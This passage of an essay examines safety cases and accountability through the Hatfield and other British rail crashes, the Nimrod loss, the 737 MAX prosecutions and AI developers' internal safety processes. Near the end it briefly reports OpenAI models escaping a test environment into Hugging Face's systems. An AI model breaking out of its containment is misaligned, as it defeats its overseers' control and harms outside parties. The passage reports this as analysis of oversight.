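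A train operator or leasing company had to show that its vehicles met the industry's standards. It usually passed this task to the supplier, which had to appoint an independent body to do the work. Kemp says these bodies had a "tick box" culture. They could confirm that a vehicle met each standard without considering how it would affect the track.

### The wheel and the rail

A train's wheels press on the rail over a very small area. On a curve, a flexible suspension lets each axle turn slightly to point toward the curve's center. A stiff suspension holds the axles nearly parallel, so the wheels drag along the rail. After enough trains have passed, the steel cracks from rolling contact fatigue. Engineers call this gauge corner cracking when the cracks start at the inner top corner of the rail. The cracks grow slowly through the rail's hardened outer layer and then much faster through its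 core.

This hazard grew out of decisions that different people made for good reasons, and nobody decided to accept it. Designers gave coaches stiffer suspensions so they would run steadily at high speed. By the measure Kemp uses, the coaches in the Hatfield train were more than twice as stiff as the previous generation, and a single locomotive pulled them with more than twice the force of an older power car. Infrastructure managers swapped worn left and right rails to postpone buying new ones, but the swapped rails fit the wheels badly. After privatization, train operators and Railtrack were unsure which of them had to keep the wheel flanges greased, and many greasing devices turned out not to be working.

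A train operator could correctly state in its safety case that its coaches met the standards, and Railtrack could correctly state in its own that contractors inspected the rails, but the danger came from the coaches and rails in combination. Identifying it required a hazard log that covered both, and Kemp found that no organization was tracking such risks as the railway changed.

British Rail had not solved the problem either. It studied this kind of fatigue in the 1970s but never mentioned it in its specifications for new trains, including the one that crashed. Kemp discloses that he was engineering director of the company that designed the locomotive. A governance explanation is convenient for a train designer, though he also gives the technical reasons why newer trains were harder on the track.

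### The rail at Hatfield

On October 17, 2000, an express train run by Great North Eastern Railway (GNER) derailed at about 115 miles per hour near Hatfield, north of London. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. A rail on a curve had shattered. Prosecutors said it broke into 300 pieces. Balfour Beatty maintained that section of track for Railtrack.

Accounts disagree about when the companies learned of the damage, but all give them at least 11 months to act before the crash. Rail Magazine's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* gives the figure of 11 months. Prosecutors said 21 months, according to Clement's (2005) court report, *Hatfield rail fault `known for 21 months'*. The industry's own inquiry found evidence that Railtrack had known of cracks for two years, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report*.

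World Socialist Web Site (2001), a partisan outlet reporting on a leaked draft of that inquiry, says quarterly ultrasonic tests showed serious fatigue that needed immediate action, and that someone proposed replacing the track within six months. *The importance of Corporate Memory in accident investigation*, by Greg Morse of the industry's safety body, gives the result for this rail as "untestable". In an ultrasonic test, a probe sends sound into the rail and picks up the echo from the bottom, but surface cracks can block the sound. An untestable rail may be only slightly damaged or about to break, so the result was a reason for caution.

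A letter written in December 1999, which official investigators later saw, warned that Railtrack's specification did not adequately guard against this type of fatigue. By about April 2000 a new rail was lying beside the old one. According to the Evatt Foundation, an Australian think tank, it would probably have been installed sooner if Railtrack and the engineers had been able to agree on a time during the busy summer. Prosecutors alleged that in June a manager from each company agreed to set new deadlines for repairs that were already overdue. All five managers who stood trial were acquitted. A crew ground the rail in September to prolong its life. About a week before the crash, staff checked the line by eye and took no action. World Socialist Web Site (2000) reports that the new rail was due to be installed that November. Morse quotes someone involved as saying they had "never been trained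 to recognise Gauge Corner Cracking".

| Company | Its job | What it knew | How money affected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railtrack | Control the line, set speed limits and supervise contractors | The rail needed replacing, and broken rails were increasing nationally | Train operators paid it for access; it owed them compensation for delays |
| Balfour Beatty | Inspect and maintain the track | The rail was badly cracked, and many other repairs were overdue | Early maintenance contracts generally paid a fixed sum, so extra work cut profit |
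| Renewal contractor | Lay the new rail | Which jobs Railtrack had ordered | Earned its fee by doing the job, but needed Railtrack to close the line |
| GNER | Run the trains safely within Railtrack's limits | How its trains performed, but it relied on Railtrack for the state of the track | Lost passengers when trains were slow; received compensation |

Kemp says the line needed far more maintenance than Railtrack had budgeted for in its contract with Balfour Beatty. Railtrack saw signs that Balfour Beatty was doing too little. Morse quotes a complaint, apparently from Railtrack's zone director to Balfour Beatty, that the contractor was not providing "resources adequate to tasks and scope of the maintenance contract".

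Railtrack was poorly equipped to judge the work. Its compliance and engineering manager for the area told investigators he could not follow technical discussions of track work. The manager responsible for quality standards said, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety", although the job description required excellent knowledge of it. Railtrack had passed much of British Rail's engineering expertise to its contractors. It had also chosen to replace track according to its condition rather than at fixed intervals, which Morse points out requires excellent knowledge of that condition.

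Some people at Railtrack's headquarters did understand the problem. In 1999 David Ventry, the company's professional head of track, blamed poor maintenance for the rise in broken rails, from 755 in 1997/98 to 937 the following year. He warned that the balance between commercial pressures and safety was "overwhelmingly towards the commercial". Two months before the crash, the rail regulator, Tom Winsor, reported that Railtrack had tolerated "large numbers of defects", according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Track record*.

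Official investigators concluded that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage inspection and maintenance effectively, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty. Kemp complains that their 250-page report hardly discussed how the railway had come to depend so heavily on inspection.

Divided contracts are a fairly good explanation for the delay in laying the rail, because one company had to find the fault, another had to schedule the closure and a third had to do the work. But trains were still passing at 115 miles per hour, even though Railtrack could have imposed a speed limit without waiting for anyone. One of its managers admitted afterward that a limit would have "vastly" reduced the risk.

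Railtrack's finances partly explain why the trains were not slowed. Suppose that slowing them until the new rail arrived would have cost £300,000 in compensation, an invented figure. Morse puts the compensation and other costs Railtrack faced after Hatfield at £733 million. On those numbers, a speed limit was worth its cost if the chance of a derailment was more than about 1 in 2,400. Someone concerned only with profits would have slowed the trains if they thought the cracked rail might well break, but not if they thought the risk was 1 in 10,000. A shortage of engineering knowledge and a wish to avoid delays therefore both made a speed limit less likely. There was also a wider backlog of faults. Prosecutors said inspectors had found about 200 in the first 43 miles out of London, and that following the rule book would have closed King's Cross station.

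Before the Hatfield crash, staff had found the hazard and ordered a replacement rail, whereas the staff who wrote the Nimrod safety case missed or misjudged the main danger. Having someone else write Railtrack's safety case would have made little difference unless that person also had the power to slow the trains.

### Ladbroke Grove and Potters Bar

A year earlier, the Ladbroke Grove collision had exposed a divided responsibility that involved no contractor. A Thames Trains service passed signal SN109 at red and hit an express. Drivers had passed that signal at red eight times before, The Independent reports. Bridges and electrical equipment obscured signals in the area, and drivers had to count across from one side to work out which signal applied to them, according to Railway Gazette. In February 1998 a train had stopped just short of a collision after passing SN109.

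Thames Trains trained the driver, and Railtrack controlled the signal, SN109. Lord Cullen's inquiry found Thames Trains' training "slack and less than adequate", and nobody had warned the driver about SN109. He also found a "lamentable failure" by Railtrack to act on recommendations from inquiries into two earlier incidents. First Great Western, another operator, had asked Railtrack to improve the signaling. Railtrack's staff did not appreciate how far faulty infrastructure contributed to drivers' errors, and The Independent adds that Railtrack had so many groups working on similar problems that they caused confusion. Responsibility can therefore become unclear between departments of one company as well as between companies.

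In May 2002, a train derailed at Potters Bar on a set of points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks. Seven people died. HSE attributed the crash to loose nuts, but its second interim report left liability unclear, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE report on Potters Bar rail crash equivocal*. Nuts could also have come loose on an undivided railway, so the crash is more relevant to whether Railtrack had become a better customer of its contractors. In July 2002, 21 months after Hatfield, a minister told Parliament that Railtrack's chief executive was still "drawing up plans" to manage and monitor contractors' work better (Hansard, 2002).

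### Cullen and the reforms

Cullen heard evidence about consultants who wrote railway safety cases and examined who should accept the cases. In the second part of his report, published in September 2001, he concluded that a commercial company should not set safety standards for other commercial companies or assess their safety cases. Railtrack received these powers when HSE expected it to remain in the public sector "in the medium term", according to Thompsons Solicitors' *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*. The government sold it within about two years and left the powers in place. Ministers immediately accepted all 74 of the report's recommendations, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*.

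By then, ministers had dealt with part of the problem. Under *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* (2000), HSE accepted train operators' cases as well as Railtrack's. This removed Railtrack's conflict of interest over its customers. It would not have prevented the Hatfield derailment, because HSE had been responsible for accepting Railtrack's own case since 1994.

Railtrack collapsed financially after Hatfield, and Network Rail, which had no shareholders to pay, replaced it in October 2002. In 2003 it decided to take all routine track maintenance back from contractors, and it finished the next year, though it still used contractors for renewals. Track inspectors now worked for the company that could slow the trains, and an inspector who asked for more track work no longer reduced an employer's profit on a fixed contract.

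Bringing the work in-house put responsibility in one place, but it did not prevent the next serious failure of this kind. In February 2007 a train derailed on badly maintained points at Grayrigg, in northwest England, killing one passenger. Network Rail's own staff had missed an inspection. SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment* reports that accident investigators found the company had "an incomplete understanding" of how to design, maintain and inspect the bars that hold such points together. In 2012 Network Rail pleaded guilty to failing to provide adequate standards, training, tools and resources for this work, according to Swift (2012), in *Office of Rail Regulation v Network Rail Infrastructure plc*.

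In 2006, new regulations, partly intended to carry out a European directive, replaced railway safety cases with safety certificates for train operators and safety authorizations for companies that manage track. To obtain either, a company describes its system for managing safety. Responsibility for enforcing rail safety moved from HSE to the Office of Rail Regulation on April 1 that year. The company that runs the trains or manages the track still writes the document, and a public regulator still decides whether it is good enough.

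The government now plans to reunite much of the railway. The Railways Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would create Great British Railways, a public body that would manage the track and run most of England's passenger trains. It would bear the costs of both softer suspension and worn rails, so it could weigh one against the other. Freight companies, equipment suppliers and the firms that lease out trains would remain separate. The government intends the rail regulator, now called the Office of Rail and Road, to keep its safety role.

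### Did privatization make the railways less safe?

Three fatal crashes in under three years persuaded many people that privatization had made Britain's railways less safe. Andrew Evans, a professor of transport risk management at Imperial College London, tested this using data on almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003 and the most important non-fatal train accidents. Accidents were already declining under British Rail, so a lower accident rate after privatization would not have shown that privatization improved safety. Evans therefore extended the earlier trend past 1994 and compared it with what actually happened.

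Suppose, using invented numbers, that British Rail had ten accidents of some type in its last year and that the number was falling by 5% a year. If the trend continued, there would be about 43 over the next five years. A total of 35 would be eight below the trend, but a count of that size typically varies by six or seven either way by chance, so the difference could easily be luck.

Evans found fewer accidents than the trend predicted in every class. Only deaths in collisions and derailments were higher than expected, because Ladbroke Grove killed so many people. He found no evidence that privatization had made safety worse. BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007) reports his estimate that about 150 people were probably alive who would have died if the old trends had continued. In a later review of several countries, Evans again found no evidence that restructuring had harmed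 safety, though he had few studies to draw on.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a fragmented railway must be more dangerous overall. It is weaker evidence that fragmentation helped, because nobody knows whether British Rail's trend would have continued, sped up or leveled off. The period also includes the aftermath of Hatfield, when the industry slowed trains and replaced rails across the country. Kemp says Network Rail's heavier program of track work eventually needed a 200% increase in subsidy. Some of the later improvement may therefore have come from repairing what Railtrack had neglected. Changes in reporting rules also make it hard to compare many figures from before and after 1994, as a minister began to explain to Parliament in Hansard (2001). These changes probably affect counts of fatal accidents less than counts of minor ones.

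The journalist Christian Wolmer, whom the BBC quotes in reply to Evans, argues that privatization contributed to the crashes. He and Evans can both be right, because a railway can become safer overall while one kind of hazard becomes deadlier. Suppose 100 people a year die on a railway, ten of them because of hazards that cross company boundaries. If those ten deaths double while all the others fall by 30%, the total drops to 83.

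Something similar happened with broken rails. Ventry reported that they rose 24% in a single year, much faster than traffic could plausibly have grown, which took the total well above the average of about 750 a year that Morse gives for 1970 to 2010. This happened while Evans found total accidents running below trend. Few broken rails derail a train, so the increase would hardly affect the number of fatal accidents until one did.

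Later figures support defenders of the divided railway. *Privatisation Improved the Railways*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, notes that the rate of broken rails per million train-kilometers in 2003 was the lowest for 40 years. Hazell, writing in Rail Engineer, reports that the number of broken rails fell from 952 in 2000 to 68 in 2021/22. Track and trains remained in separate organizations throughout, so better management and more money could control this hazard without reuniting them. But maintenance moved in-house during the same period, and the totals cannot show how much that contributed.

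To separate the effects of fragmentation from those of a shortage of money, researchers would need records of hazards that more than one company had to control, such as cracked rails, poorly visible signals and broken flange greasers. The records would have to show who found each hazard, how long it went unfixed and how many times it passed from one organization to another. Researchers could then compare these hazards, before and after 1994, with ones that a single company could fix alone. If fragmentation caused the trouble, only the shared hazards should have gone unfixed for longer after privatization, whereas a shortage of money should have delayed repairs of both kinds.

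Researchers could also compare each maintenance area before and after Network Rail took the work in-house, counting overdue repairs and broken rails per train-kilometer and allowing for traffic, the age of the rails and spending on renewals. They would have to interpret a rise in recorded defects carefully, because inspectors might report more faults once finding them no longer cost their employer money. Broken rails would be a better measure because they are harder to leave out of the records.

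## Does personal accountability improve safety cases?

Managers at Railtrack knew that the Hatfield rail needed replacing, but none of them slowed the trains. Some people think managers make such decisions more carefully if they expect to answer for them in court, so they want a named person to be accountable for every safety case. On this view, QinetiQ's staff would have been less willing to sign off the Nimrod safety case without reading it if they had personally risked losing their careers or going to prison.

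Others think blame makes safety cases worse. An engineer who may face prosecution over a doubtful assumption has a reason not to write the doubt down. An organization can also present one person's punishment as the end of the matter and keep the budget and deadlines that made the mistake likely.

Ordinary accident investigations avoid assigning blame, but Haddon-Cave named people where he thought it "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest", according to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*. He also recommended a "just culture", in which managers punish recklessness but not honest mistakes.

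### Before and after the signature

Both sides can be right, because a threat of punishment affects people differently before and after they sign. Beforehand, it gives them a reason to read. Suppose an engineer signs a safety case and later realizes that he misread a test. Admitting it will cost him *M* in lost pay and promotion. If he keeps quiet, there is a chance *q* that somebody finds out, and he then loses *M* plus an extra penalty, *H*, for hiding it. He does better by admitting the mistake only if

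*M* < *q* × (*M* + *H*), or *H* > *M* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

If *M* is £10,000 and *q* is 5%, the penalty for hiding, *H*, has to be more than £190,000. An employer that doubles *M* to make people read more carefully also has to double *H*, or more of them will stay silent. But if the employer waives *M* for anyone who reports a mistake promptly, even a small *H* is enough. Signers who never notice their mistakes would still face *M*, so they would still have a reason to read carefully.

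### Who can be punished in Britain

| Tool | Who answers | What the accuser must show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's offense under the Health and Safety at Work Act | Any employee | Failure to take reasonable care | Two years in prison |
| Director's or manager's offense under the same act | Senior people in a company | The company broke the law with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect | Two years in prison |
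| Gross negligence manslaughter | Any individual | A breach of duty that caused a death and was bad enough to be criminal | Life in prison |
| Corporate manslaughter | The organization | A gross failure in managing its activities caused a death, and senior managers played a substantial part | Unlimited fine |
| Professional discipline | A chartered engineer | A breach of the profession's code | Loss of the title |

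Prosecutors used to find it very hard to convict a large company of manslaughter, because they had to prove that one very senior person was personally guilty. They brought no manslaughter case over Ladbroke Grove, and the law firm CMS's *Corporate killing* describes the criticism that followed. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 lets prosecutors rely on failures by senior management as a whole. No individual can be guilty of the corporate offense, even as an accomplice, so the act increased the legal risk for companies but not for directors.

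A defense minister, Mark Lancaster, told a House of Commons committee that the MOD is subject to the 1974 act but has Crown immunity from prosecution under it. Its staff do not have that immunity. Prosecutors can therefore charge an official who signed a bad safety case, but they cannot charge the ministry, even if it gave the official too little time to read the case.

### Named duty holders

After the Nimrod Review, the armed forces named duty holders for flying at three levels, from the head of each service down to the unit. Each receives a personal letter of authority. Haddon-Cave wanted the letters to make clear that a senior officer who delegates authority remains responsible. The current rule, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020*, says that accountability may suffer without duty holders.

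The MAA External Audit Panel reviewed the scheme in 2012. Its report, *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, found that duty holders understood their responsibility for risk to life, but that the idea still needed work at lower levels. It also found that engineers in airworthiness posts had to be chartered, which gives them a professional title to lose. The panel mostly checked whether the MOD had made the changes, so its report cannot show whether safety cases improved.

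People can fairly be held accountable only for what they control. The Military Aviation Authority's *Notification of Authorized Amendment* (2015) states that duty holders were more accountable for safe operation than for airworthiness or maintenance, because they had no authority over the standards of that work. However, the hot duct on the Nimrod was an airworthiness problem, and personal accountability is weakest for such problems unless a duty holder who doubts the engineering is willing to ground the aircraft.

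High-rise housing has a different scheme. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022. The Act requires a "principal accountable person" to prepare a safety case report for each occupied residential block in England that is at least 18 meters or seven storeys tall. This "person" is usually a company or a council, because the duty falls on whoever owns or must repair the structure. The government dropped a plan to require a building safety manager for each block. Prosecutors can still charge a company's directors, but the safety case may not name any individual.

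### After the Nimrod Review

Eight of the ten people Haddon-Cave criticized had worked on the safety case: three at BAE Systems, three on the MOD team and two at QinetiQ. The other two had run the MOD's logistics organization while it was cutting costs.

The defense secretary told Parliament in 2009 that two RAF officers, former MOD team leader Baber and his colleague Eagles, had moved to staff posts with no safety duties, according to The Independent. In December he said that RAF police were investigating, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *New air safety body to be launched*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011) reported that military investigators had found enough evidence to charge Baber. He was promoted to air commodore after the crash and had retired that January.

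No charge followed. Owen's *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* reports that Baber never faced disciplinary action and that officials saw no "realistic prospect" of convicting him. By then he had an executive job with a leading supplier to the MOD. Trish Knight, whose son Ben died on the aircraft, said that nobody had faced any action. BAE Systems and QinetiQ may have disciplined their own staff privately, but no sanction against any of the five appears to be public.

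Knight's account of the investigation supports those who distrust blame. She says a senior investigator told her that Baber replied "no comment" to every question and that BAE Systems employees sent identical letters declining to help. The company responded that the employees had no legal obligation to take part. Baber had earlier given evidence to the inquest and talked to Haddon-Cave about the pressures on his team. Suspects are entitled to stay silent, and many would on a lawyer's advice, but those earlier conversations would have been more useful than the police interviews to anyone trying to learn how the safety case went wrong.

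### After Hatfield

In July 2003, prosecutors charged Balfour Beatty and Railtrack's successor, along with 12 individuals. Six of the 12 faced manslaughter charges as well as health and safety charges, according to Railway Gazette.

| Individuals | Most serious charge | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Railtrack's chief executive and its safety director | Health and safety | A judge dismissed the charges in September 2004 |
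| Railtrack's zone director | Manslaughter | The judge dismissed the manslaughter charge at the same hearing, and he never stood trial |
| Three Railtrack managers and two Balfour Beatty employees | Manslaughter | The judge ordered acquittals on manslaughter in July 2005, and the jury acquitted all five of the other charges in September |
| Four more Balfour Beatty employees, including a former managing director | Health and safety | Prosecutors dropped the case in October 2005 |

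*Railtrack executives have Hatfield crash charges dismissed* (Clement, 2004) reports that the first dismissals led to new calls for tougher laws. The trade magazine *Building* reports that the judge had found a sound initial case against the last four defendants. Prosecutors thought the earlier verdicts had weakened that case, and they wanted to spare the bereaved families another year of waiting.

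The manslaughter charges against both companies failed too. Balfour Beatty then pleaded guilty to a health and safety offense, and its lawyer called its breaches "significant when aggregated with failures on the part of others" (Railway Gazette). The jury convicted Network Rail, which had inherited Railtrack's liabilities.

The judge fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Network Rail £3.5 million over the Hatfield crash. He called Balfour Beatty's failure the worst sustained industrial negligence in a high-risk industry that he had seen (BBC News, 2005, *Firms fined over Hatfield crash*). He fined Network Rail less because money spent on a fine could not go to rail safety. The Court of Appeal later cut Balfour Beatty's fine to £7.5 million because the gap between the two fines was too large (Taylor, 2006, *Company's rail crash fine reduced to £7.5m*). The appeal judges thought a fine should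 be big enough to affect shareholders, who would then press managers to obey the law. Network Rail had no shareholders, so a fine put less pressure on its managers.

### After the 737 MAX

Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* alleges that in November 2016 he discovered an important change to MCAS and hid it from the FAA, which then deleted MCAS from a report that airlines used to plan pilot training.

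The central question at the March 2022 trial was whether Forkner knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. After seeing odd behavior in a simulator, he had messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." A senior engineer testified that he confirmed the change when Forkner later phoned him. But a Boeing test pilot testified that the simulator had malfunctioned, and the defense pointed out that nobody had a record of the call and that Boeing's engineers kept sending Forkner's group an outdated document. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours, according to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*. One juror thought the problem was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication" (FLYING).

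Fraud requires intent, so ignorance is a complete defense. Under a fraud law, a person who signs safety documents therefore faces less legal risk if they don't ask what the engineers have changed. A duty to take reasonable care works better because failing to ask can itself be an offense.

Boeing avoided a criminal trial. In January 2021 the government charged the company with conspiracy but deferred the prosecution under a deal that included a $244 million criminal fine and cleared Boeing's senior management. The government later agreed to drop the case if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and took remedial action (Fifth Circuit (2026)). The trial judge said the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Appeal judges upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley (2026), *5th Circ.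 Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). In August a Delaware judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for later safety failures, including a panel that blew out of a MAX in January 2024 (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

### Did the people who set the budgets answer for them?

Forkner recommended what pilots should learn about the 737 MAX, but he did not design MCAS or make Boeing's promises to airlines about simulator training. Although his messages showed he felt pressure to keep costs down, the court never explored what his managers had asked for.

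After the Hatfield rail crash, prosecutors charged even Railtrack's chief executive. But Railway Gazette complained in 2003 that the ministers, officials and advisers who had designed the divided railway would escape accountability, whatever happened to the managers trying to run it. The magazine later wrote that the jury had accepted a similar argument from the defense. English juries do not give reasons, so this is an inference from the verdicts.

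Haddon-Cave criticized the two heads of logistics who oversaw the savings program, although the RAF police investigated only Baber and Eagles. The MOD's reforms left the service chiefs responsible for releasing aircraft to fly. Blackburn objected in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable* that ministers, who set the budget, still had no direct accountability. Money is still tight, and in NAD Group's *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, published on the 20th anniversary of the crash in September 2026, a director of engineering at the MOD body that buys equipment warned that "significant resource challenges" must not become a distraction.

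Prosecutors have a practical reason for charging people near the work, because they need to connect a defendant to a particular decision, and a signature or a message does this well. An executive who demands a 20% saving can truthfully say that nobody told the engineers to skip a hazard. A safety case could make an executive's influence easier to trace by recording who set its budget and completion date, and who refused any request for more time. The same record would help junior signers show that they had asked for more time.

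### Employees who disagree

An employee who thinks the company's safety claim is wrong may be the only person able to correct it, and has the most to lose by trying. Haddon-Cave proposed that airworthiness engineers should be able to contact the regulator without going through their managers, and the 2012 auditors found that the engineers could do so.

In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a danger to health or safety to their employer or to an official regulator. It protects those who go to the press or other outsiders only under stricter conditions.

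California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects whistleblowers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

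These rules may not protect an employee who reports that a safety case overstates its evidence, because the employee may have found neither a breach of the act nor a catastrophic danger. They also do not protect reports to outside evaluators, the people most likely to understand a technical objection.

The second gap matters in a dispute at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not describe the violations in more detail.

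The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. In an open letter, the three said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three fear that what the company said about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly. Dent (2026) also reports this concern in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

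A company can legitimately protect its secrets, even from an evaluator it has invited in, but an employer could also use a policy on secrets as a pretext for removing a critic. An independent investigator could help to determine which happened here by comparing the messages with the written policy and checking how OpenAI had treated people who shared similar material for commercial reasons. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong may now tell evaluators less than the policy allows.

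### What other industries have measured

No court convicted anyone over the three disasters, so a manager who looked at the record would not expect prison. None of the prosecutions concerned a signature on a safety case. Better evidence comes from industries where people sign often and researchers can count the results.

Since 2009, British rules have required the lead partner on a company audit to sign the report in their own name. Carcello and Li, in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), found that auditors then qualified their opinions more often and that company accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Audits also became more expensive. In the United States, firms began naming the partner in a separate filing in 2017, and Cunningham and colleagues, in *What's in a Name?* (2019), found no clear improvement. Signing a report may make partners more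 careful than being named in a database does, though other differences between the two countries could also explain the results.

The evidence from medical lawsuits is less encouraging. Mello and colleagues' *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) studied American military hospitals, where serving troops could not sue over their treatment but their families could. Doctors treated the troops about 5% less intensively, with no measurable harm to their health. The extra treatment given to patients who could sue seems similar to the extra pages in a safety case written to protect its author. But insurers or employers usually pay when a doctor loses a lawsuit, so these studies are weaker evidence about penalties that people bear themselves.

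Denmark took the opposite approach in 2001, with a law that gave pilots and air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported their mistakes promptly. Failing to report remained an offense. Reports to the country's air traffic control company rose from 15 in the year before the law to more than 900 in its first year. The increase fits the calculation about *M* and *H*, but the law changed several things at once, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

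### An experiment on signatures

The two sides make different predictions, so one experiment could test both. A regulator would randomly assign officials to three groups and give them safety cases containing planted faults. In the first group, a department would sign the case. In the second, a named official would sign and face a personal penalty, such as a lost bonus, for missing a serious fault. In the third, the official would face the same penalty but could escape it by reporting the mistake within a few days of discovering it. After everyone had signed, the regulator would send each signer new test data that contradicted part of the case.

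If supporters of accountability are right, named officials will find more of the planted faults before signing. If critics are right, officials in the second group will be slower than the department to reopen the case when the new data arrive. Both could happen, and the third group would then show whether officials with an escape clause still read the case carefully but reopen it sooner.

The MOD may already have useful records. It introduced duty holders for flying soon after the Nimrod Review, and extended them to other hazardous activities in 2016 (Ministry of Defence (2020)). Researchers could compare accidents and incident reports in those activities before and after 2016, using flying as a control because it already had duty holders. They would need to allow for changes in the amount of dangerous training, and to count people's reports of their own mistakes separately from reports of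 other people's.

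## Do AI developers face the same conflict?

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to bring its safety cases in-house. AI developers already write theirs in-house, but they also design, run and sell their systems. For the Nimrod, different organizations did those jobs.

| Question | BAE Systems | An AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the case? | The MOD's project team | The developer, or a law that applies to it |
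| Who designed the system? | BAE Systems' predecessors | The developer, which is still changing it |
| Who runs it? | The RAF | The developer, for its own staff and for paying customers |
| What does the author sell? | The safety case | The model |
| What does bad news cost the author? | More analysis, and criticism of its predecessors' designs | A later release, while rivals carry on |
| Who accepts the case? | The MOD's project team | The developer's own executives |
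| Who is in danger? | The customer's crews | Mostly people outside the company |

A contractor on a fixed fee is tempted mainly to do too little analysis. An AI developer has less reason to save on analysts, who cost little compared with what a model can earn, but it loses money when they conclude that the model is not ready. Its financial interest is therefore more likely to affect how it rates risks and what it concludes, although a developer in a hurry may also leave hazards unresolved.

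The developer avoids some of BAE Systems' difficulties. The employees who write its safety case can question the engineers who trained the model and see how their colleagues use it. But most of the people an AI model could harm never see a draft of its safety case.

### Who could be the intelligent customer?

No buyer commissions an AI developer's safety case, supervises the work or can send it back. A bank that wants to use a model can ask to see the case, but by then the developer has trained the model and the developer's staff may be using it. If the bank refuses to buy, it protects only its own customers.

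OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release. A well-staffed institute could tell a good safety case from a bad one, and a government buying AI for its own ministries could insist on seeing a safety case first. But the institute can only advise unless the law lets it refuse permission to release a model.

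Some people inside AI companies both understand the systems and have power over safety decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal group recommends safeguards, senior leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. At Google DeepMind, company councils approve the response when a model reaches a warning level, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). These reviewers understand their systems better than the Nimrod project team understood its aircraft, but like that team, they work for an organization that wants the system in service.

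### Pressure to release, and decisions against it

Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's policy on when to pause development. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes him as saying that the policy put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to conclude that its models fell short of the capabilities it covered. Reaching one of those capabilities could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its rivals carried on. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. His admission of pressure is more persuasive than his defense of those calls, because the admission does not make the company look good.

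Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. This removed a safeguard, but it also made it easier for the company to be candid, because admitting that a model has crossed a threshold no longer obliges it to stop.

A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives with concerns about how the company was monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its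 catastrophic-risk team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI has also made decisions that cost it money. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by scoring its attempts at tasks) on its latest models for two weeks. It had also put its largest planned run on hold and kept many other jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and said the security measures had caused "great cost and delays."

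These decisions followed an embarrassing accident, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a hazard that only its own staff knew about. But the company also cited preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks. It chose to act on an uncertain result from its own work, at its own expense. It released Astra in early September with its highest rating for cyber risk.

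### What developers now write

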